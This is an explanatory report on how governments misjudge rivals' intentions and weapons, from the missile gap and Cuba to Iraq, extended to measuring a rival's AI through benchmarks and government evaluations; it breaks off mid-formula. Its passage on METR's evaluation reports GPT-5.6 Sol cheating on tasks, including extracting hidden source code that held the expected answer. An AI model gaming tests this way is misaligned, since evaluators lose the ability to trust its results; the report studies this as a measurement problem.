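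President Carter's advisers disagreed about Soviet involvement in Africa. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, with no mention of Soviet military strength. By early 1979 Brzezinski thought the Soviets were following a grand design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought they were acting on opportunities as they arose. Carter wavered until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, which changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything before it. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna in June and thought they understood each other. According to Mabel González Bustelo's review in *Global Policy* of Yarhi-Milo's later book on the subject, Carter had personally asked Brezhnev there to stop intervening in Africa, so the invasion felt like a betrayal.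 Vance thought the invasion was mainly defensive.

During the Carter administration, the intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they argued in terms of military strength. Those that judged the Soviet Union stronger expected it to behave more aggressively.

In Britain, personal impressions and assessments of rearmament both failed as guides to Germany's intentions. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and judged him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He gave up this view only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939 and broke its promises to him. The British Chiefs of Staff, who reasoned from German rearmament, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it went to war in September 1939. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had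 judged Germany's intentions more accurately by mid-1934, relying on Hitler's writings, German speeches and broadcasts, and the militarisation of German society.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, since that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended. She studied only Western democracies as observers, because other governments' archives are too thin, so her cases cannot show how China judges American intentions. Her evidence on intelligence agencies is weaker for Britain than for the United States, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff seldom discussed intentions.

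### What agencies can learn from a rival's AI

An agency that judges a rival's intentions by counting weapons has trouble with AI, because it must know whether what it has found is a weapon before it can ask whether the weapon is meant for attack or defence. Scholars call the ease of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones distinguishability, which is high for tanks and low for data centres.

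In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey (2024) applied the idea to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. He worked at OpenAI, which makes such models. He argues that the models that make a country's economy more productive also strengthen its armed forces, so a rival cannot easily tell which purpose a government has in mind. He rated how well an outsider could distinguish the two uses at different points, based on his own judgment rather than an experiment.

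| What an outsider might examine | Distinguishability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and a finished model fits into fairly small files |
| Training data | Low | Most of it is general, though the smaller datasets used to specialise a model reveal more |
| Computing power | Low to medium | Large training runs use visible amounts of power and water, but the same chips serve many purposes |
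| Software built on the model | Medium | Its purpose depends on who uses it |
| Military hardware | High | Armed forces build it for particular tasks and test and deploy it in ways outsiders can observe |

AI models become harder to classify as civilian or military as they improve. A system that can only steer a car has few other uses, but one that can plan and analyse documents could help a retailer or a general staff. Adapting it for military work may take only a little extra data. A rival's armed forces may also run their AI on older chips, so an agency that watches only the most advanced chips could miss military systems.

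A rival can infer limited aims from a weapon with a narrow use. Hickey gives the example of the American Aegis missile defence system. Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would have been little use against Russian missiles and seemed to be aimed at Iran. A general-purpose AI model cannot reassure a rival in this way, so it is harder to apply Glaser's idea of defensive forces that deter without threatening.

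Private ownership adds to the uncertainty. Hickey notes that the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor got up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA, while today's AI companies earn theirs mostly from civilian customers. He proposes a conversion rate, which is the improvement in a country's military capability divided by the civilian improvement that caused it. If civilian models improve by 10 percent and military capability by 9 percent, the rate is 0.9, which he treats as a sign of low distinguishability. In 2024 he judged the rate to be low because models were too unreliable for most military work, but he expected it to rise.

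But the conversion rate measures how much civilian progress helps the army, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to tell civilian work from military work. Fairchild's work had a high conversion rate, yet anyone who knew its customers could tell what its chips were for. The hardest case for an agency is a company that sells mostly to civilians and whose next model might or might not matter to the army.

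AI may also help the agencies. Hickey expects foundation models to be good at finding patterns across satellite images, sensor readings and documents, which analysts lack the time to go through. But the models also make convincing false information easier to produce, and he leaves open which effect will be larger.

### What leaders can learn

AI also makes leaders' impressions less useful. A president who meets a rival leader can still form a view of that person's sincerity, but neither leader builds the models, and neither may know what a company's next model will be able to do. The most vivid evidence about AI is often a public demonstration, such as AlphaGo's victories over champion Go players, which shows what a rival can do but not what it intends.

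Automation could also make a rival's actions harder to interpret. *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, a Just Security commentary, recalls that Kennedy's main question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go. He could have learned little about that from an attack that a machine launched by mistake. The commentary also cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of an accidental attack by an AI system than of a human error, because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine. If so, leaders may see hostility in the decision to automate even if nobody intended the attack. The commentary recommends more diplomatic contact to make up for the loss of human judgment in military systems.

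### From a firm's ties to a state's intentions

When a government cannot tell what a technology is for from the technology itself, it can look at who owns it. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a 2025 Oxford master's thesis, Brian Kot argues that American officials have done this with China. Kot points out that Taiwan's lead in advanced chips worries Washington less than China's technological rise does, so the technology alone cannot explain the alarm.

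He lists two kinds of evidence about individual firms. Military contracts and executives with military backgrounds suggest that the armed forces will get the technology. State ownership, Communist Party organisations inside a company and "golden shares", which can give the government a veto, suggest that the state could demand it. If such ties seem common, or if new companies keep appearing to replace the ones Washington has blacklisted, officials stop judging firms one by one and start to suspect the whole country.

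Kot uses this to explain a change in American export policy. From the 1990s, the United States generally approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As officials found it harder to separate Chinese companies from the state and the army, they moved toward limits on the whole country, including the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. Under the newer policy, a Chinese company can do little to prove that its purposes are civilian.

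To infer a rival state's intentions from one of its AI companies, a government must establish that the company has a capable model, that the state can make the company hand it over, and that the state means to use it against others. Ties between the company and the state support only the second point. In Singer's formula, those ties raise the estimate of what the rival could do with its AI, but judging what it wants requires other evidence. A government that skips the third point treats capability as intent, much as the agencies did with Soviet missiles.

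Kot cites scholarship finding that the United States has a larger and more mature system for combining technology with security than China has, and that its public and private institutions are more closely integrated. American AI companies have also moved from refusing military work toward accepting it. By the same reasoning, Beijing should regard every American AI laboratory as a potential arm of the Pentagon. Kot notes that China has seen the American defence industry as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s.

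His evidence comes from one pair of countries, as he acknowledges, and he relies mainly on English-language sources because he wants to know how American observers saw China. Such sources can show that officials talked about these ties as they tightened controls, but cannot easily establish that the ties caused the change. Washington may have grown suspicious of China for other reasons and then begun to see Chinese companies' ties to the state as sinister. Taiwan does not settle the matter either, since it is friendly as well as technologically advanced. A better test would compare a friendly and a hostile country whose firms are equally close to the state.

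Kot also treats the United States largely as a single observer. If Yarhi-Milo is right, the president and the agencies may use the information about firms differently. Contracts, shareholdings and party organisations can be listed and counted, so agencies may use them as a partial substitute for counting weapons. González Bustelo suggests that American leaders may have judged China's intentions from less systematic evidence than military estimates.

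### Can anyone know what a rival will want?

Leaders may be right to discount their agencies' judgments of a rival's intentions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said that when he briefed the president he had to accept that Carter, who had met Brezhnev, might understand the Soviet leader better than the agency did. George Tenet, a later director, said that intelligence is much better at counting heads than at knowing what goes on inside them. Shultz had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union, and Reagan's judgment of Gorbachev looks better in hindsight than theirs.

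Leaders cannot reliably judge a rival's intentions from meetings alone. Chamberlain met Hitler and wrongly trusted him. Reagan also came to trust Gorbachev after meeting him, but he could check his impression against Soviet troop withdrawals and reforms. A promise about AI is harder to check, because a government can keep developing a model's military uses while outsiders see only its civilian ones.

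The political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, doubts that either method can work. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on that article, he argues that only a handful of people know a state's plans, and that peaceful and aggressive states both have reasons to hide them. Even an accurate reading would soon go out of date. Jervis made a similar point about new leaders, but Rosato adds that technological innovation can also change a state's intentions. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because a government that wants only security today might want more once it had a decisive advantage, and it may not know this about itself.

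Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument to the end of the Cold War. He says Washington and Moscow remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and kept competing. This is closer to Yarhi-Milo's account than it sounds, because Reagan and Shultz became convinced that Soviet aims had changed while Weinberger and the intelligence agencies did not. Whether the United States remained uncertain therefore depends on whose view is taken to represent it.

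In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) debated with Rosato whether great powers can discern each other's intentions at all. How serious Rosato's doubts are depends on how much certainty a government needs. Under the decision rule for arming, a leader who faces an ordinary weapon can choose conciliation while still far from sure of the rival's intentions. The doubts are most serious when leaders expect AI to be decisive, because only near certainty would then reassure them.

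## What did governments do when they misjudged a rival's weapons?

When American governments misjudged a rival's weapons, their responses ranged from a secret bargain to an invasion. The United States underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb and failed to expect Soviet missiles in Cuba. It overestimated the Soviet missile force of the late 1950s and Iraq's weapons in 2002. It made these errors even though weapons, which can be photographed, should be easier to judge than intentions. Learning the truth did not always change the policy. The United States kept building missiles for years after its officials learned that the Soviet Union had no lead.

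### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. It repeated those dates on 20 September. The Soviets had already tested a bomb on 29 August, and on 3 September an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the explosion.

Espionage was part of the reason for the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American bomb project, had passed its secrets to Moscow. Without American secrets, the Soviets could not have built their own bomb so quickly, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The project's scientists had also misjudged a rival, because they feared that Nazi Germany was racing them to a bomb. Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, according to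 the same article.

President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, and his advisers then argued over whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. A committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. This gave Truman a political alternative, but in January 1950 he chose to go ahead with the bomb. Some officers wanted to go further. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, quotes an Air Force general, Orvil Anderson, who said he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if given the order. The Air Force suspended him.

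Washington learned within weeks that it had been wrong, so the build-up was a response to the corrected estimate. In April 1950, officials drafted NSC 68, a plan for a general military build-up that treated 1954 as the year when the Soviets would have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. Truman did not commit the money until North Korea invaded the South that June, so the Soviet test alone cannot explain the rise in spending. The American stockpile then grew from about 1,000 atomic weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1961, according to the National Park Service. By then the policy had another purpose, because President Eisenhower was relying on nuclear weapons to save money on troops.

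### The missile gap, 1957–61

After the surprise of 1949, American analysts had reason to fear underestimating the Soviets again, and their next large errors were overestimates. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviets flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times, and American analysts later forecast that the Soviets would have 500 bombers by 1961. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not build nearly that many. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach America from Soviet territory, and two months later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalls that analysts shifted their fears from bombers to missiles and kept the figure of 500.

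Analysts worried more about a surprise attack than about the number of missiles. The United States relied mainly on bombers, which were kept at a limited number of air bases. If the Soviets had several hundred missiles, they might destroy most of the bombers on the ground, leaving Washington unable to retaliate in strength or resist Soviet threats.

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the February 1960 national estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers with the actual number, which analysts worked out later.

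| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate of the agencies | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts knew the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge and used a supercooled fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

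CIA analysts noticed that something was wrong. Comparing the Soviet programme with the American one, they calculated that a large missile deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they found no sign of them. By early 1960 they had identified no operational launch sites outside the test range. The CIA could partly explain this because its U-2 spy planes had not photographed large areas of the Soviet Union. The Air Force thought the sites existed and the search had missed them. On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers in a U-2 on a mission to photograph suspected sites. The flight might have settled the question, but its failure ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

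Beliefs about Soviet intentions had also influenced estimates of how many missiles the Soviets had. The head of Air Force intelligence thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so he expected it to build more missiles. Kaplan adds that nearly everyone in the intelligence agencies believed the Soviets wanted the ability to strike first. A dozen missiles would not be enough for a first strike, so analysts who found little evidence of missiles hesitated to report so low a number. Yarhi-Milo found the same circular reasoning in the agencies in the 1980s.

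Soviet leaders encouraged Americans to overestimate Soviet missile strength. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he said what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. At the JFK Library, the historian Tim Naftali argued from Russian records that the Soviets feared an American attack and were bluffing to hide their weakness.

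#### Kennedy's campaign

Eisenhower resisted a large build-up in response to the missile gap, and in January 1961 he told Congress that the gap showed every sign of being a fiction, as the bomber gap had been. John F. Kennedy, by contrast, promised throughout his 1960 campaign to spend more on defence. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy received intelligence briefings during the campaign, so he was not simply ignorant of the doubts about the gap.

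Friedman's *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy* reports, from the campaign's papers, that some of Kennedy's advisers considered foreign policy his greatest weakness against Richard Nixon, the vice president. They wanted him to promise a military build-up so that he would look vigorous and Nixon complacent. Public demand does not explain the promise, because only 22 percent of voters in a 1960 Gallup poll that Friedman cites thought the country spent too little on defence. Nixon could not easily match the promise without repudiating Eisenhower.

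Friedman also tested the idea on present-day Americans, who rated imaginary presidential candidates with five foreign policy positions each. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher for strength of leadership, on a four-point scale, than candidates with five dovish ones, although respondents did not agree with them more. A politician can therefore gain from promising arms that voters do not want. The papers show how Kennedy's advisers viewed the politics of promising more arms, but they do not show that he disbelieved the missile gap. He may have both believed the Air Force's numbers and found them useful.

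#### The truth, and the build-up that went on

In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, told reporters that there was a missile gap but that it was in America's favour, as he recalls in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. Kennedy was angry at the headlines and said the next day that it was too early to judge. Over the following months, American satellites photographed Soviet territory, and Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told the CIA and the British that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent.

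On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies issued a corrected estimate, since published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They thought the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers and would have 75 to 125 by mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. The Air Force still thought the Soviets had about 50 and would have 250 by mid-1963.

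The correction changed much less than it might have. Two days later, McNamara recommended buying 100 more Minuteman ICBMs in protected silos, 50 mobile ones and six submarines armed with Polaris missiles, according to a copy of his memorandum at the National Security Archive. He may have settled on those numbers before he saw the new estimate, but the build-up continued long afterwards. By the end of 1967, 1,000 Minuteman missiles were on alert, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. Kennedy's science adviser had thought a few hundred long-range missiles would be enough to deter the Soviets, while the general in charge of the bomber force wanted 10,000.

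Kennedy doubted that the United States needed to build so many missiles. "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," he said in December 1962, in a discussion transcribed in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962). He argued that the country could not strike first without suffering unacceptable damage, so its missiles were useful only for deterrence, and it already had enough for that.

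One reason the build-up continued is that, in Singer's terms, the agencies had sharply lowered their estimates of present and future Soviet capability but had barely changed their estimate of Soviet intent. In September 1961 they still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. They also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

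Politics also made the build-up hard to stop. After Kennedy's death, President Johnson's budget director, Gordon, proposed slowing parts of the Minuteman programme. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* lists the objections he expected: the Soviet position was uncertain, the military chiefs had already accepted less than the Air Force wanted, and Congress and the public might reject a budget that, for the first time, contained no further strategic build-up. By then officials had to justify stopping the build-up, even without a missile gap.

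An accurate count also brought a new danger, because a government that learns it is ahead may be tempted to use its lead, just as one that thinks it is behind may panic. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a meeting on 20 July 1961 at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Some of them apparently thought that American missile superiority might make such an attack possible in late 1963. Historians have disputed how far the briefing amounted to a proposal.

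### Cuba, 1962

In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly described American nuclear superiority, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil but many shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. Historians often count this among his reasons for sending them there, along with his wish to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion.

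In an estimate of 19 September 1962, which Alpha History reproduces, the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets were unlikely to put ballistic missiles in Cuba and that their build-up there was meant to deter an attempt to overthrow Castro. They were wrong about the missiles but partly right about the motive. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts. *Monday, October 8, 1962*, a chapter of the published recordings of Kennedy's meetings, recounts that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told McCone that the Soviets "would not go so far".

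The Soviets planned to ship 36 medium-range and 24 longer-range missiles to Cuba, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and Khrushchev meant to tell Kennedy about them after the congressional elections in November. A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, while the Soviets were still building them. Kennedy considered air strikes and an invasion but chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. The crisis ended when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. By December his advisers were planning how to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up their Jupiters, according to the notes to Bundy's *Last Conversation with the President before NATO Meeting of December 1962*.

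In this case new information did change the policy. Kennedy had been issuing warnings, and after the discovery he combined a military response with a political one. Within a year the two governments also agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But the Americans still underestimated the Soviet forces in Cuba. The Soviets had about 40,000 troops there, several times the American estimate, and short-range nuclear weapons that could have been used against an invasion. The Americans did not learn of those weapons until decades later. If Kennedy had invaded, relying on the photographs, his troops might have faced a nuclear attack that none of his advisers had planned for.

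### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a nuclear weapon within the decade if no one stopped it. The State Department's analysts doubted the nuclear claims. Other agencies cited Iraq's aluminium tubes as evidence of uranium enrichment, but experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets.

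American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles, only some old and degraded chemical munitions. They concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, though Saddam Hussein wanted to recover these capabilities once sanctions ended. He had been ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Before the invasion, the wish to avoid being fooled again had also influenced American analysts, because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than the CIA had believed.

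President George W. Bush demanded that Iraq disarm, and United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and wanted more time, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. Stigler notes that by then most Americans believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The estimate cannot have been the origin of the policy, because senators asked for it in September 2002, after the administration had begun to make the case for confronting Iraq. Vice President Cheney had already said in August that there was no doubt Iraq had such weapons. This fits Jervis's warning that a leader's picture of a rival may follow from the policy. The intelligence probably helped the administration win support for the war, and it may have convinced some undecided officials.

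After the search for weapons in Iraq failed, Bush defended the war by arguing that Saddam had kept the ambition and the knowledge to make them. American troops stayed until 2011. Stigler regards the invasion as the main cause of the rise of several terrorist groups in the region, including Islamic State.

### The cases compared

| Case | Estimate | Truth | Response | After the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
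| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Most likely in 1953 | Tested in August 1949 | Hydrogen bomb, then a general build-up | Correction prompted the arming |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | 140–200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 4 | Promised and began a missile build-up | Build-up continued |
| Cuba, 1962 | Missiles unlikely | Missile sites under construction | Warnings, then blockade and a secret bargain | Both sides withdrew missiles |
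| Iraq, 2002–03 | Chemical and biological weapons, renewed nuclear programme | No stockpiles, no active nuclear programme | Invasion | Occupation continued |

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated the same rival. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States overestimated Soviet missiles only briefly, during the missile gap, and then underestimated for much longer how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. An agency's last mistake may predict its next one better than any permanent bias does, since the analysts who overestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 2002 were trying not to repeat their underestimate of 1991.

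Governments also responded in different ways when they discovered an unexpected weapon. Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test in 1949, while Kennedy blockaded Cuba and bargained when he learned of the Soviet missiles there in 1962. Truman could not remove the Soviets' knowledge of how to build a bomb, but Kennedy could still get unfinished missile sites removed from a small island that the US Navy could surround. Iraq could neither deter nor defeat an invasion. In October 2002, the month of the Iraq estimate, the Bush administration also accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It stopped fuel shipments to North Korea and later joined talks, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Governments that believed a rival had dangerous weapons used force when it looked feasible, which depended on their judgment of the rival's strength rather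 than its intentions.

These cases can't establish a rule about how governments respond. They are famous because the United States got something badly wrong and a crisis or a build-up followed. A fair sample would also include accurate estimates and errors that led to nothing. Stigler calls an avoided confrontation a "quiet success" and notes that historians rarely write about it. The United States made the estimates in all four cases, and it has unusually strong forces and distant enemies. Other events also influenced policy, including the Korean War in 1950 and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The missile gap shows that correcting an estimate doesn't always reverse the policy, but four cases can't show how often it does.

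### Threat inflation and reasonable caution

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. In an article for the Arms Control Association, the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann finds several sources of it in the missile gap. For years, intelligence agencies had estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public compared this figure with how many the United States planned to build. In January 1960, the secretary of defense told Congress that the estimate now showed what the Soviets probably would do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the measure to make the threat look smaller. High estimates could also bring money to the Air Force and votes to Democrats.

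Stigler argues that the United States could have tolerated the Soviet missiles in Cuba, since it survived when the Soviet arsenal later grew more than tenfold. Kennedy thought the chance of war was "between one in three and even", so Stigler suggests he may have run the greatest unnecessary risk in American history. Stigler admits that he is deliberately arguing against the usual bias. But surviving a larger arsenal later does not prove that accepting a secret deployment in 1962 would have been safe. Khrushchev might have concluded that he could take similar risks over Berlin.

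A government that does not know the truth can reasonably overestimate a rival without inflating the threat. Missiles take years to build, so Kennedy had to decide in 1961 on the force he would need in the mid-1960s. John Prados, another member of the JFK Library panel, distinguished what a spy can count from what nobody can yet know, such as how many missiles a rival will decide to build in five years. Khrushchev was also threatening West Berlin and acting as if he were ahead. Naftali asked how a president without good intelligence could safely assume that Khrushchev was bluffing.

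McNamara (1967) made this defence himself in *Mutual Deterrence*. He said the Soviets had few ICBMs in 1961 but had the factories to build many more, and since the United States could not be sure of their plans, it had to insure itself. By about 1970 they had more than 1,000. McNamara did not count the Soviet build-up as a vindication, because he thought the American build-up had influenced Soviet plans. If he was right, the United States had helped to create the threat it was insuring against.

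A government can also add a safety margin twice. Suppose analysts think a rival has 100 missiles but report 200 to be safe, and planners who trust the report then buy enough weapons to face 400. Each group has only doubled the number, but the government is arming against four times as many missiles as its analysts think the rival has. If the analysts instead reported 100 and stated the chance that the figure is much higher, leaders could decide for themselves how large a safety margin they want.

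How easily a government can reverse its response matters as much as its estimate of the rival's weapons. Kennedy could tighten or lift the blockade as he learned more, and the blockade gave Khrushchev time to back down. The United States could in principle have stopped the Minuteman programme, but the programme had gained supporters who wanted it whether or not there was a missile gap. Bush could not have restored Iraq to its condition before the invasion, even if he had accepted the inspectors' findings a month later.

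## How well can a rival's AI be measured from outside?

A government can test a rival's released AI models well enough to rank them, and in 2026 most tests put China's best models several months behind America's. But it cannot get a single figure for the rival's strength, because the results depend on the tasks, the test set-up and the scoring. A model's score is also a poor guide to what the rival's army can do with the model.

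Two governments may look at the same models and reach different conclusions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that two states could then go to war because each expected to win. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which matter, that people can support any story about who leads by choosing carefully.

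### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, are the easiest evidence to get because AI developers publish their own results, but the developers also choose which results to publish. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks, with Kimi K3 beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the list contained no cyber tests and no serious mathematics.

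A government does better to run its own tests. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on cloud chips. It first checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. On a public set of science questions, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 at 90 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 91. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The private test is better evidence, because no developer could have trained a model on its questions.

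Closed models are harder to test because outsiders can use them only through the developer's service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were switched off so that they would not refuse to attack the test systems. A Chinese agency would be unlikely to get such versions from American companies. If it tested the public versions, it might mistake refusals for a lack of skill.

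Computing power leaves physical traces, but it is a loose guide to a model's quality. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released the following January. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index of general capability and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and it has no such estimate for most of the 2026 models it lists.

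A country's chip supply is a better guide to how many copies of a model it can run, and how fast. Other inputs, such as electricity, can mislead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as an advantage in AI. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits how much of the rest China can use for AI.

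Signs of military use show that an army is interested in AI, and sometimes which companies it works with. For example, The Cipher Brief (2026) cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, according to which DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese military's effort to modernise its healthcare systems. This is military use, but it is weak evidence about AI for drones or targeting. The article also reports the US intelligence agencies' judgment that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. That is an aim, and Qian thinks Americans often mistake the Chinese government's stated ambitions for achievements.

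Spying could reveal a model before its developer announces it, but the model's capabilities would still be hard to measure. The spy Oleg Penkovsky could correct the American missile estimate in 1961 because the question was simply how many missiles the Soviets had. A spy in an AI company would bring back internal test scores, which have the same faults as published ones, or a copy of the model, which someone would still have to test.

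### One model, several answers

Even testers with the developer's help may not get one answer. In June 2026, METR, an American non-profit, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access that no foreign agency could expect, including the model's raw reasoning. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks it completes with 50% success, based on how long they take skilled humans.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three results, depending on how it treats such attempts:

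- Counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than its competitors. Which figure matters to a rival government depends on what it fears. Cheating is a failure if the government wants to know whether the model can do long engineering projects, but a government worried about hacking would learn something relevant from a model that breaks into its own test.

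The test set-up can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

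The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best score on the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the model's higher score, 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, but a foreign government that read only the headlines would have seen a jump from 7.8 to 99.9 percent.

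ARC Prize publishes both Standard harness and Provider Adapter scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, so it suits a government that wants to know who is ahead. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a rival could do with its own model, since the rival would use its own best tools. Foreign testers without those tools would probably underestimate the model.

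### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China lags the United States in AI are usually given in months. The common method is to take a Chinese model, find the American model that was about as good, and count how much earlier the American one came out.

CAISI finds the match with a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

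p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

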